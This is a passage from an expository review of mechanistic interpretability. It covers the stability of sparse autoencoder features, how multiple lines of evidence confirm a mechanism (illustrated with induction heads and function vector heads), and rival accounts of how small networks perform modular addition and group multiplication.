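Sparse autoencoders raise the same question about features, because two analysts can train autoencoders on the same activations and get different dictionaries. Dictionary size is one cause. Lin and Liu describe experiments in which Leask and colleagues moved features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one and found that about a third of the larger one's features had no equivalent in the smaller one. Leask and colleagues also found that features from the larger dictionary could break down into combinations of other features, so a bigger dictionary doesn't simply get closer to a final list of basic features.

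Paulo and Belrose found that even autoencoders of the same size can learn substantially different features when they differ only in their random seed, according to Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026). To measure which features reappear, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and changed only the random starting weights. They counted a feature as reappearing if another autoencoder had one pointing in a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7).

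About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The team chose that ratio because unstable features are active less often. Unstable features tended to respond to superficial things such as fragments of words. More training reduced the share of unstable features, but only to about 8%.

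Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not random. Different runs may have described the same region using different axes. The team tested this idea on artificial data with 80 features in general directions and 20 that all lay in one plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the features they learned in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

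The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear than that from the artificial case. The region covered by the unstable features had an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, compared with 80% for the stable ones. Two regions that large will overlap considerably anyway. Gerasimov and colleagues say they haven't shown that every unstable feature arises in this way.

Stability is worth measuring because automatic explanations of a model's features can score well even when few of those features are stable, as a control with a randomly initialised GPT-2 showed. Stability also depends on the type of autoencoder. An older design had almost no unstable features, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately.

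### One mechanism described too finely?

The regions beneath the unstable features suggest that the analysts in all these disagreements may have found the same mechanism and differ only because they describe it in too much detail. Hu and colleagues recommend looking for the level of description at which an account stays constant, since an algorithm may persist while the components that carry it out change.

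Bayat Makou and colleagues offer the most direct support. They used a copying task in which a model sees a sequence of words, then some unrelated words, then the start of the sequence again, and must supply the word that followed it the first time. They sorted words into four bands by how common they were in the training data, added a mixed condition, and extracted three circuits per condition from each of five Pythia models. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits overlapped by an average of only 38.5% within the same band and 36.6% across bands.

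Edges that appeared only in the circuits for rare words also helped with other words, which is evidence that rare words don't need a mechanism of their own. In Pythia-1.4B, adding one condition's own edges to the edges common to all conditions raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that condition and by 73 points on the others. In all but the smallest model, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuit's accuracy. Many of the common edges involved induction heads and heads that attend to the previous token, which researchers already believed transformers use to copy sequences.

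The team also tested whether their method could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue and confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components. Their tests distinguished the two, which makes the negative result for word frequency much more convincing.

Mahale anticipated the reply and compared the circuits' successes and failures prompt by prompt, since circuits that carry out one mechanism should tend to fail on the same prompts. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, almost exactly the rate that unrelated errors would produce (Cohen's kappa was 0.015). However, many of these circuits barely worked, with the smallest averaging 51% accuracy, and two broken circuits can fail on different prompts even if both are fragments of one mechanism. The 78–93% agreement that Bayat Makou and colleagues found between their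 circuits is no more decisive, because two unrelated circuits that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of examples.

The two studies are compatible because Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and changed the words, while Mahale changed the method. The method seems to matter in the copying task too. When Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced the excluded activations with averages instead of values from corrupted prompts, the edges common to all conditions almost stopped working in the three largest models. Two analysts can therefore expect to agree on the outline of a simple mechanism, though not on its exact connections, if they share a method, but they have much less reason to expect agreement if they each choose their own.

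A coarser description is useful only if it still explains something about how the network works. For example, "Earlier heads mark what came before each word, and later heads use the marks to find and copy the next one" leaves out individual edges but lets analysts predict what should happen when they disable either group of heads. The two algorithms for XOR can't be reconciled in the same way, because the only description that covers both is that the network computes XOR, which analysts already knew before examining it.

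## How do several findings together confirm a mechanism?

Analysts who use the same method may agree only because they share its mistakes. Agreement between different methods is better evidence for a mechanism, provided the methods tend to go wrong in different ways.

### Why agreement between methods counts for more than repetition

In 1840 the philosopher William Whewell coined the phrase "consilience of inductions" for cases where an explanation drawn from one class of facts also accounts for a quite different class. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, explains the orbits of the planets and also the tides and the slow wobble of the Earth's axis. In 1981 William Wimsatt used the term "robustness" for a related idea, that we have good reason to think something is real when we can detect it in several independent ways.

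The usual illustration is the physicist Jean Perrin's case for atoms, which some scientists in the early twentieth century still regarded as a convenient fiction. Perrin collected more than a dozen estimates of Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. The estimates were based on the jittering of particles in water, radioactivity, the blue of the sky and other phenomena, and most fell between 6 and 7 × 10²³. If atoms did not exist, it would be hard to explain why such different calculations gave about the same number. Agreement among a dozen repeats of one calculation would have been weaker evidence, because a false assumption would have affected every repeat equally.

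Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. The likelihood ratio of a test result is how many times more probable the result is if a claim is true than if it is false. If several tests are independent, their ratios multiply. Suppose a proposed mechanism starts with odds of 1 to 9, a probability of 0.1, and passes three independent tests that each have a likelihood ratio of 4:

$$\frac{1}{9} \times 4 \times 4 \times 4 = \frac{64}{9}.$$

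The probability is now 64/73, or about 0.88. If one artefact could produce all three passes, the second and third tests add no evidence, and the probability is only 4/13, or about 0.31.

Most real cases lie between these two. Suppose that a true mechanism always passes all three tests and a false one passes each test a quarter of the time. Let $s$ be the probability that a shared artefact makes a false mechanism pass all three. Otherwise, it passes each test independently with probability $p$, where $s + (1-s)p = 1/4$. The combined likelihood ratio is $1/(s + (1-s)p^3)$.

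| Probability of a shared artefact ($s$) | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability that the mechanism is real |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 0.88 |
| 0.05 | 17 | 0.65 |
| 0.125 | 7.8 | 0.47 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.31 |

Even a 5% chance of a shared artefact severely limits how strongly the tests can confirm the mechanism, and more tests of the same kind can't remove that limit. The combined ratio can never exceed $1/s$, which is 20 here, so the probability stays below 0.69 however many of these tests the mechanism passes. Passing one further test that has a ratio of 4 and that the artefact can't affect would raise the probability from 0.65 to 0.88.

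Wimsatt warned about this kind of false agreement. Biologists had built many mathematical models in which natural selection between groups turned out to be weak. But the models shared a simplifying assumption, that migrants from all the groups mix in a single pool, and this assumption was itself unfavourable to group selection.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, offer a measure that captures part of Whewell's idea. They define the co-explanation of an explanation $E$ as

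$$\mathrm{CoEx}(E) = \log \frac{P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)},$$

which is large when $E$ makes the findings $x_1, \dots, x_n$ much more probable together than its predictions for each one separately would suggest. Imagine two abrupt changes during training, each equally likely to fall in any of 20 periods. An explanation on which one change causes the other can't say when either will happen, but it gives a probability of 1/20 that both fall in, say, the fourth period. Multiplying the separate probabilities gives 1/400, so the co-explanation is log 20. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that current interpretability methods often neglect this virtue.

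### Which interpretability methods are independent?

Tests with different names can easily share a weakness, so it matters whether an error that lets a false claim pass one test would also help it pass the other.

| Evidence | How it could mislead | Evidence with the same weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Patching one component | The patch opens a route that ordinary runs don't use | Interchange interventions, distributed alignment search |
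| Ablating one component | Other components compensate, or the replacement value upsets later layers | Other types of ablation, to varying degrees |
| Attention patterns | The head attends to a token without affecting the answer | Probes, which can also find information that the network doesn't use |
| Reading the weights | The analysis leaves out MLPs or other interactions | Hand-built copies of the proposed algorithm |
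| Watching training | Something else develops at the same time | Comparisons between finished models |
| Retraining with a changed design | The change has other effects | Retraining on different data |

Two rows of this table can still depend on each other if a researcher uses the same prompts or measure for both. In the study of indirect object identification, for example, most of the patching experiments used the same templates and the same measure, the logit difference. The test that fed names through the Name Movers' copying matrices used neither, so it added more evidence than another round of patching would have.

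A subtler problem with a shared measure is that several tests may agree correctly about what it tracks, while researchers use the result to support a claim about something else. This is roughly what happened with induction heads, which researchers have tested in more ways than almost any other mechanism in language models.

### How an induction head works

An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. Barez and colleagues use the sequence A B C A B, where the natural continuation is C. The induction algorithm needs two heads in different layers.

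| Position | Token | What the previous-token head adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | nothing useful |
| 2 | B | "A came before this" |
| 3 | C | "B came before this" |
| 4 | A | "C came before this" |
| 5 | B | "A came before this" |

The earlier head, called a previous-token head, attends from each position to the one before and copies that token's identity forward. The induction head sits in a later layer. At position 5, its query contains the current token, B, and its keys contain what the previous-token head wrote. The query best matches the key at position 3, which also contains B. The induction head therefore attends to position 3 and copies the token there, C, which raises C's logit.

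One ordinary attention layer can't do this, because without the earlier head the key at position 3 contains no information about B. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues found the circuit in two-layer transformers without MLPs and determined from the weights how the two heads work together.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their behaviour, so the definition can be applied to larger models. The test feeds the model a random sequence of tokens twice. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the current one in the first copy of the sequence (prefix matching) and raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Because the tokens are random, knowing which words usually go together doesn't help.

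The definition of an induction head describes a behaviour that at least two mechanisms can produce. In GPT-2, the team saw evidence of a second mechanism, in which an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head then attends to the position after it.

### Six arguments about in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in large transformers. In-context learning is a model's ability to use its prompt to perform better without changing its weights. Many researchers use the term for few-shot learning, where a model picks up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues used a broader measure, which later work calls the token-loss difference. It is the model's error on the 50th token of a text minus its error on the 500th, so a high value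 means the extra context helped.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" gives six lines of argument and rates each one separately for the claims that induction heads contribute *some* in-context learning and that they contribute *most* of it. In this table, the rating for "some" comes before the slash and the rating for "most" comes after it. A dash means no rating.

| Argument | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
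|---|---|---|---|
| Timing in training | Medium / medium | Medium / medium | Medium / medium |
| Changed architecture | Medium / medium | Medium / medium | Weak / weak |
| Ablation | Strong / strong | Strong / medium | – / – |
| Examples of abstract copying | – / – | – / – | Plausibility / plausibility |
| Known mechanism | Strong / weak | Strong / – | Medium / – |
| Extrapolation from small models | – / – | – / – | Analogy / analogy |
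| Overall | Strong / strong | Strong / medium | Medium / medium |

The argument from timing rests on 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters. In models with more than one layer, the difference in token loss between positions 50 and 500 jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, as induction heads formed. A difference of 0.4 means that the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, on a geometric average. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models also became better at completing "Dursleys" once it had appeared, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", an error that a copying mechanism should produce because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

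The timing could still be misleading. Perhaps models learn at that point to combine heads across layers in general, and induction heads are only one result. For the large models, the team also had only 14 or 15 snapshots from all of training, which makes a coincidence less surprising.

To test the link more directly, they changed the architecture so that a head could mix the previous token's key into the current one:

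$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1},$$

where training sets $\alpha$ and $\sigma$ keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1. The key for C now contains some information about B, so a single layer is enough for induction. One-layer models, which otherwise never make the jump, now made it, and two-layer models made it earlier than usual.

The strongest evidence came from ablation. In small models without MLPs, almost all of the token-loss difference seemed to come from induction heads. The same experiment is harder to interpret in models with MLPs, because the MLPs may contribute by interacting with the heads. There were no ablations for the large models.

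For large models, "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" relied partly on striking examples. When a sentence appeared in English, French and German, one head in the 13-billion-parameter model attended to the next word's counterpart in the earlier versions. Another head handled lines such as "June lion: 0" and "purple snake: 2", where the number depended on whether the line paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. This head placed about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category. Both heads also met the definition of an induction head on random tokens, though the translation head's copying score was only 0.20, compared with 0.89 for a head that copied text literally.

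The remaining arguments are more theoretical. A head that finds earlier examples and copies what came next must improve some predictions. This is good evidence that such heads account for some in-context learning, but little evidence that they account for most of it. The training curves of small and large models look alike, so the simplest guess is that the same mechanism operates in both.

These six arguments amount to fewer than six independent tests, partly because the extrapolation is inferred from the other five. Timing, architecture and ablation could mislead in different ways, which strengthens the case, but all three relied on the same measure, the token-loss difference. Olsson and colleagues were open about this choice and called their evidence for large models preliminary and indirect. Other researchers came to treat induction heads as the main mechanism of few-shot learning, although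 the team had barely tested few-shot learning.

### How the circuit forms

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied the circuit in a setting where a model could succeed only by copying from the prompt. They trained two-layer transformers without MLPs on sequences of images and labels. Each sequence had two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image of one of those characters. The model had to give the matching label. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so memorising them did not help.

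The network first learned to guess between the two labels in the prompt, which gave it 50% accuracy. Its accuracy then rose abruptly to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

Several of the eight heads in the second layer became induction heads, and they did overlapping work. Removing the strongest one lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, to 98%. Removing all the others instead also gave about 98%. Someone who only removed heads one at a time would have concluded that hardly any of them mattered. In separate training runs, each head could learn the task with the rest of its layer disabled, though more slowly than the full network. The extra heads seem to have helped the network learn faster, even though the trained network could do without them.

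Singh and colleagues also intervened during training, by fixing some activations at the values an ideal circuit would produce so that the network had to learn only the rest. They found three parts whose interaction seems to cause the sudden jump:

- the first-layer head attends to the previous token and passes it on;
- the induction head matches its query to the right key;
- the induction head copies the label to the output.

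When only one part was left to learn, the error fell smoothly or nearly so. In a simple mathematical model that explains this, the output depends on a product $a \times b \times c$, so improving $a$ achieves little while $b$ and $c$ are close to zero. Progress is slow until all three have grown a little, and then it speeds up. Supplying the entire first layer made the jump much sharper (about 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000) but did not remove it, so waiting for previous-token heads can't be the only cause of the delay.

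Changes to the data also affected the three parts differently. The network took longer to learn the matching, but not the copying, when there were more kinds of character, and longer to learn the copying, but not the matching, when there were more labels. This is strong evidence that the proposed parts are real, because a mistaken division of the circuit would have been unlikely to produce such separate effects. However, the evidence comes from a very small network on an artificial task where copying was certain to be the answer.

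Other work showed that in-context learning doesn't always last. Singh and colleagues cite a 2023 study, involving some of the same researchers, in which models in a similar setting learned to use the prompt and then stopped as training continued. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) traces this to competition with a strategy that relies more on information stored in the weights. Models learned to use the prompt faster, but the other strategy eventually replaced it. When the image in the prompt was identical to the one in the question, in-context learning persisted.

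This matters for the argument from timing because induction heads may account for most in-context learning when it first appears but much less by the end of training. Olsson and colleagues had said that their case was stronger for the moment of the jump in in-context learning.

### Function vector heads

Few-shot learning has another candidate mechanism. In 2023 and 2024 two groups found that a model's activations can contain a compact representation of the task it is doing, such as "give the opposite". Adding this representation, called a function vector, to the activations on a prompt without useful examples can make the model do the task. A few attention heads supply most of the vector. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) extracts a separate vector from each prompt, while earlier studies usually averaged over many prompts.

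*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares function vector heads with induction heads in 12 models, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Yin and Steinhardt identified induction heads by how the heads attended to repeated random tokens. To identify function vector heads, they gave the model examples with shuffled answers, patched in each head's average output from correct examples, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

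In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function vector score had no heads in common. In the other five, the overlap was between 5% and 15%. The scores were still related, since function vector heads typically scored higher on induction than 90–95% of all heads. Removing the best induction heads might therefore hurt performance only because some of them also carry function vectors.

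Yin and Steinhardt spared the top function vector heads when they ablated induction heads, and spared the top induction heads when they ablated function vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating the remaining induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy by about as much as ablating random heads, while ablating the remaining function vector heads reduced it substantially. In the smallest model, ablating either kind had about the same effect.

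The results changed when they used the token-loss difference. In models above 345 million parameters, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads, although the gap narrowed in larger models. In the smallest models, neither kind mattered more than random heads, which fits poorly with what Olsson and colleagues found in small models. However, the two teams used different models, and Olsson and colleagues had not spared any heads.

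Most of the apparent conflict arises because two groups used the same name for different measurements. This is why three lines of evidence could agree in 2022 and still be a poor guide to few-shot learning.

The comparison is slightly biased towards function vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt selected them by their causal effect on few-shot tasks but selected induction heads only by where they attend. Heads chosen for raising few-shot performance unsurprisingly turn out to matter for it. Using separate tasks for selection and evaluation reduces this bias but doesn't remove it, since the tasks are of the same general kind.

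Induction heads may also matter indirectly. In the Pythia models they appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, when few-shot accuracy also began to rise. Function vector heads appeared at around step 16,000. Many of these had scored highly on induction earlier in training, but no head changed from a function vector head to an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction gives a model a simple starting point for developing function vectors. They suggest removing induction heads during training to see whether function vector heads still form, which would test the idea much better than tracking scores.

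### Copying tokens and copying meanings

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) revisits the more abstract kinds of copying. It compares language models with readers, who can sound a word out letter by letter or recognise it whole. A patient with one kind of brain damage read "canary" as "parrot", presumably because he could reach the word's meaning but not its sound or spelling.

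The study covered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and used patching to select token induction heads and concept induction heads. A token induction head raises the probability of the next token in a repeated random sequence. A concept induction head raises the probability of a *later* token in a repeated word, which suggests that it carries the whole word. When Llama-2-7b is about to repeat "windowpane", which it splits into several tokens, token heads attend to "window" and concept heads attend to the end of the word.

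The token heads and concept heads overlapped little, and ablating each group impaired different tasks. With token heads ablated, Llama-2-7b could no longer copy lists of nonsense tokens, but it could still translate words and give synonyms. Ablating concept heads made it worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. The model could copy ordinary English words after either ablation, since the other route could also copy them. When the team ablated the top 32 token heads and asked the model to copy a sentence, it produced a paraphrase.

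Two opposite patterns of damage are much more informative than one. If ablating token heads had hurt only nonsense copying, that task might simply have been the most fragile, but the reverse pattern for concept heads rules this out. The results were similar in two other models but less clear in Pythia-6.9b, and the separation was weaker for single-token words.

Patching also distinguished concept heads from function vector heads. Feucht and colleagues took the output of concept heads from a prompt that translated "child" from Spanish to Italian and put it into a prompt that translated another word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then gave the Chinese word for "child". Patching function vector heads between translation prompts changed the language of the answer but not its meaning. The two groups overlap, since the same head scored highest on both measures in both Llama models.

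The translating head in Olsson and colleagues' large model also copied random tokens. In the models that Feucht and colleagues studied, copying random tokens and translating mostly happen in different heads, which makes Olsson and colleagues' head look less typical.

### Does the mechanism exist, and how much does it explain?

Researchers have found the copying mechanism by reading weights, by watching attention on random text, by changing the architecture and by controlling parts of the circuit during training. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) adds a measure that doesn't look for repetition, ranking heads by how far their attention differs from what would be predicted from token types alone. Three induction heads ranked in the top twenty, including two that Wang and colleagues had placed in their circuit for indirect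 object identification. It is very hard to think of one artefact that would produce all these results.

The evidence for individual heads is more mixed. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found heads with prefix-matching scores of at least 0.87 in all eight small models it examined, compared with about 0.01 for a random head. But ablating the top head clearly affected copying in only some of the models, and the effect was weak or undetectable in the GPT-2 family. Spare induction heads, like those in Singh and colleagues' network, could explain this. In some models, ablating the MLP in the same layer did at least as much damage as ablating the head, so even copying may depend on parts that the two-head account leaves out.

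The claim about in-context learning has become narrower. Induction heads are important for literal copying and for predicting later tokens in a long text, but few-shot learning in the larger models tested depends more on function vector heads. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) notes the debate about what induction heads contribute but still regards them as especially promising candidates for a mechanism that many models share.

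Likelihood ratios help explain why the two claims fared so differently. A likelihood ratio compares how well a claim and an alternative predict a result. If induction heads did not exist, the results from weights, attention and architecture would be very surprising, so each result is strong evidence that they exist. But "induction heads do most in-context learning" and "induction heads do some of it and other heads do the rest" both predict that the heads form, that the token-loss difference jumps at the same time and that ablation does some harm. The likelihood ratio between these two accounts is therefore close to 1 for most of these findings, and multiplying many such ratios still gives a number close to 1. To separate the accounts, researchers had to identify the other heads and ablate each group while leaving the other intact.

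A mechanism's contribution to a behavior may not be a single number. Removing the strongest induction head from Singh and colleagues' network has little effect, yet keeping only that head is almost sufficient for the behavior. Both results are correct, and they differ because the heads can replace one another.

The share of in-context learning that induction heads explain also depends on the model's design. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compared an ordinary transformer with one that gained layers during training and one that ran the same layers repeatedly. Using the same kind of exclusion as Yin and Steinhardt, it found that the two unusual designs relied more on induction heads, including for few-shot tasks. Ablating induction heads also did more harm at later token positions, while the harm from ablating function vector heads largely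 levelled off. Researchers who report this share therefore have to specify the model, the task and the context length.

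## How are rival accounts of one mechanism settled?

The disagreement about induction heads eased once researchers noticed that two groups were measuring different things. A dispute is harder to settle when two teams train the same kind of network on the same task and describe different algorithms. This happened with small networks trained on arithmetic and related problems. Mathematicians understand these problems completely, so researchers got much closer to resolving the dispute than they could have with a language model.

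### Adding on a circle

Modular addition wraps around, as on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network memorised those pairs early on but took about 10,000 passes through the data to get the remaining pairs right, a delayed success that researchers call grokking.

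The team worked out that the finished network adds in three steps. Let $p$ be the modulus and $k$ a whole number called a frequency.

1. The network places each input $a$ on a circle at the angle $2\pi ka/p$, by storing the sine and cosine of that angle. It does the same for $b$.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the sine and cosine of $2\pi k(a+b)/p$, using identities such as $\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$.
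3. The output matrix turns the result into a score of $\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/p)$ for each possible answer $c$, and adds up the scores from several frequencies.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when its angle is a whole number of turns, which here means that $k(a+b-c)$ is a multiple of $p$. Since $p$ is prime and $k$ is smaller than $p$, this happens only when $a+b-c$ is a multiple of $p$, which means $c$ is the right answer. So the right answer scores 1 at every frequency. A wrong answer gets a different score at each frequency, and these scores partly cancel.

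For example, take $p = 7$, $a = 3$ and $b = 5$. The sum is 8, so the right answer is 1.

| Frequencies used | $c=0$ | $c=1$ | $c=2$ | $c=3$ | $c=4$ | $c=5$ | $c=6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k=1$ | 0.62 | **1** | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| $k=2$ | −0.22 | **1** | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| 1 and 2 together | 0.40 | **2** | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |
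| 1, 2 and 3 together | −0.5 | **3** | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With one frequency, the right answer already ranks first with a score of 1, but the neighbouring answer, 2, scores 0.62, so a small error could reverse their order. With two frequencies, the right answer scores 2 and the same neighbour scores 0.40.

The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of five cosines, one for each frequency, accounted for 95% of the variance in its logits, and using that sum in place of the logits reduced the error on new pairs. The weights also fit this account, since the matrix from the MLP to the logits consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only those directions halved the error, and removing them made the network worse than guessing.

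### Clock and pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a small change in a network's design leads to a different algorithm. The original algorithm, which they called the clock, has to multiply a coordinate of one input by a coordinate of the other, which attention makes possible. When they fixed attention so that it treated every token alike, their networks still learned to add modulo 59, but by a method they called the pizza.

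The pizza algorithm averages the two points on the circle and checks which line through the centre the midpoint lies on. On a clock face, the midpoint of 12 and 2 lies towards 1, and so does the midpoint of 11 and 3. The midpoint of 6 and 8 lies towards 7, on the same line through the centre. All three pairs add up to 2 on the clock, and each possible sum has its own line. However, 10 and 4 also add up to 2, and they are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line.

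The formula for the pizza has an extra factor that reflects this weakness:

$$\text{clock: } \cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p} \qquad\qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\right|\cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}$$

The factor doesn't depend on $c$, so at any one frequency both formulas rank the answers in the same order (except where the factor is zero). Checking which answer comes first therefore can't distinguish them. The formulas differ in how far ahead the right answer should be. In the pizza, its lead shrinks as $a$ and $b$ approach opposite sides of the circle.

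Zhong and colleagues tested this by restricting networks to one circle at a time. In the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variance in the logits and the clock formula for 75%, and accuracy fell to zero at particular values of $a-b$. The network with ordinary attention had no such failures. The network with fixed attention compensates by using several circles, which fail at different values of $a-b$. Its accuracy was 33% with one circle and 91% with three.

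The team then mixed fixed and ordinary attention in varying proportions. Networks switched quite sharply from the pizza to the clock as the share of ordinary attention rose, and wider networks switched at a higher share. So each algorithm seemed to describe a different range of designs correctly. But the two algorithms covered only a minority of the networks. About a third (34%) of the one-layer transformers and between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones passed the team's strict test for circular embeddings. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, and the team left those for later study.

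### Groups, representations and cosets

Modular addition is one of a family of problems based on groups. A group is a collection of operations in which doing any two in succession has the same effect as a single operation in the collection. One operation must change nothing, and every operation must have one that undoes it. The rotations of a clock face by whole hours form a group, and combining them is addition modulo 12. The 120 ways of shuffling five cards also form a group, known as $S_5$. Order matters in this group, since swapping the first two cards and then the second and third gives a different result from making the same swaps in the opposite order. A network trained on a group receives two operations and has to output their combination.

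A representation assigns a matrix to each operation so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the operations. Each rotation of a clock face, for example, corresponds to a 2 × 2 matrix of sines and cosines. An irreducible representation is one that doesn't split into smaller ones. $S_5$ has several, including a "sign" representation, which uses only 1 and −1, and a "standard" one, which uses 4 × 4 matrices.

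A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group, such as the 24 shuffles that leave the fifth card where it is. Its cosets are equal-sized blocks that divide up the whole group. Here there are five blocks of 24, one for each position where the fifth card can end up.

### Two accounts of one kind of network

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks combine group operations by multiplying matrices. On their account, the network looks up the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them to get $\rho(ab)$, and scores each answer $c$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(abc^{-1})$, where $c^{-1}$ undoes $c$. The trace is largest when the matrix changes nothing, which happens when $c = ab$. For modular addition the trace is $2\cos(2\pi k(a+b-c)/p)$, so Nanda's earlier algorithm is a special case.

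In a network with one hidden layer trained on $S_5$, the traces for the sign and standard representations accounted for 85% of the variance in the logits. Of 120 possible dimensions, the embeddings used only the 17 that these two representations need (1 + 4²). Removing the part of the hidden layer that matched $\rho(ab)$ for the standard representation made the network perform worse than guessing. The team also found the predicted patterns in networks trained on six other groups. They did not explain in detail how the neurons multiply 4 × 4 matrices.

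In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) repeated the set-up for $S_5$ and $S_6$ and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that the input to a typical neuron took only a few distinct values, one for each coset of some subgroup.

One example is, in effect, a neuron that checks whether two shuffles in sequence move a card from position 5 to position 1. Suppose the first shuffle moves that card to position $m$, and the second moves the card in position $n$ to position 1. The card ends up in position 1 only if $m = n$.

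| Position ($m$ or $n$) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input from the first shuffle, by $m$ | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Input from the second shuffle, by $n$ | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The two inputs cancel exactly when $m = n$. If they don't cancel, the card has gone somewhere else, and an active neuron raises the scores of answers that send the card elsewhere. The neuron applies a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, so it misses half of these cases. Another neuron with the signs reversed can detect the other half. There are 25 such checks, one for each pair of positions, and together they identify every shuffle.

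More than 99% of the neurons in 228 networks showed at least some concentration on cosets. Removing the other neurons left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks trained on $S_5$. The team also predicted how interventions would affect the network. Reversing the sign of one shuffle's input reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing both left it at 100%, as the cancellation requires. Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value, which should let one neuron detect both kinds of mismatch, reduced the error by a factor of several million.

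The two accounts differ on what happens in the middle of the network. Stander and colleagues found no evidence of stored matrices or matrix multiplication, except for the sign representation, where each matrix is a single number. They argued that Chughtai and colleagues had seen matrix traces in the logits because the network counts how many cosets $ab$ and $c$ share.

The logits can't settle this. In the standard representation of $S_5$, the trace for a shuffle is the number of cards it leaves in place, minus one. So if a network scores $c$ by counting how many cards $ab$ and $c$ send to the same position, its score is the trace plus one. Adding one to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so a network could match the traces perfectly without multiplying any matrices.

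### One set of vectors behind both accounts

In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found a structure that both teams had missed. The neurons use five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space, which the matrices of the standard representation shuffle just as the symmetries of a tetrahedron shuffle its four corners.

Each neuron receives $a\cdot(u - v)$, where the first operation $x$ determines which of the five vectors is $u$, the second operation $y$ determines which is $v$, and $a$ is a fixed direction that the neurons share. The input from $x$ therefore takes at most five values, one per coset, and is also built from the entries of one representation's matrices. The two earlier teams had each correctly described one of these properties in the same neurons. Wu and colleagues proved that a function has both properties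 exactly when it has this form.

The new account also shows how the neurons find the answer. For a proposed answer $z$, let $g = x^{-1}zy^{-1}$, which changes nothing exactly when $z$ is right. Adding up one neuron for each pair of vectors gives $z$ a score of

$$f(z) = -\sum_{b,\,b'} (b\cdot gb')\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big[a\cdot(b-b')\big].$$

If the vectors have length one, the product of two different vectors is −1/4 and the product of a vector with itself is 1. Substituting these values gives

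$$f(z) = \text{constant} - \frac{5}{4}\sum_{b'} \mathrm{ReLU}\big[a\cdot(gb'-b')\big].$$

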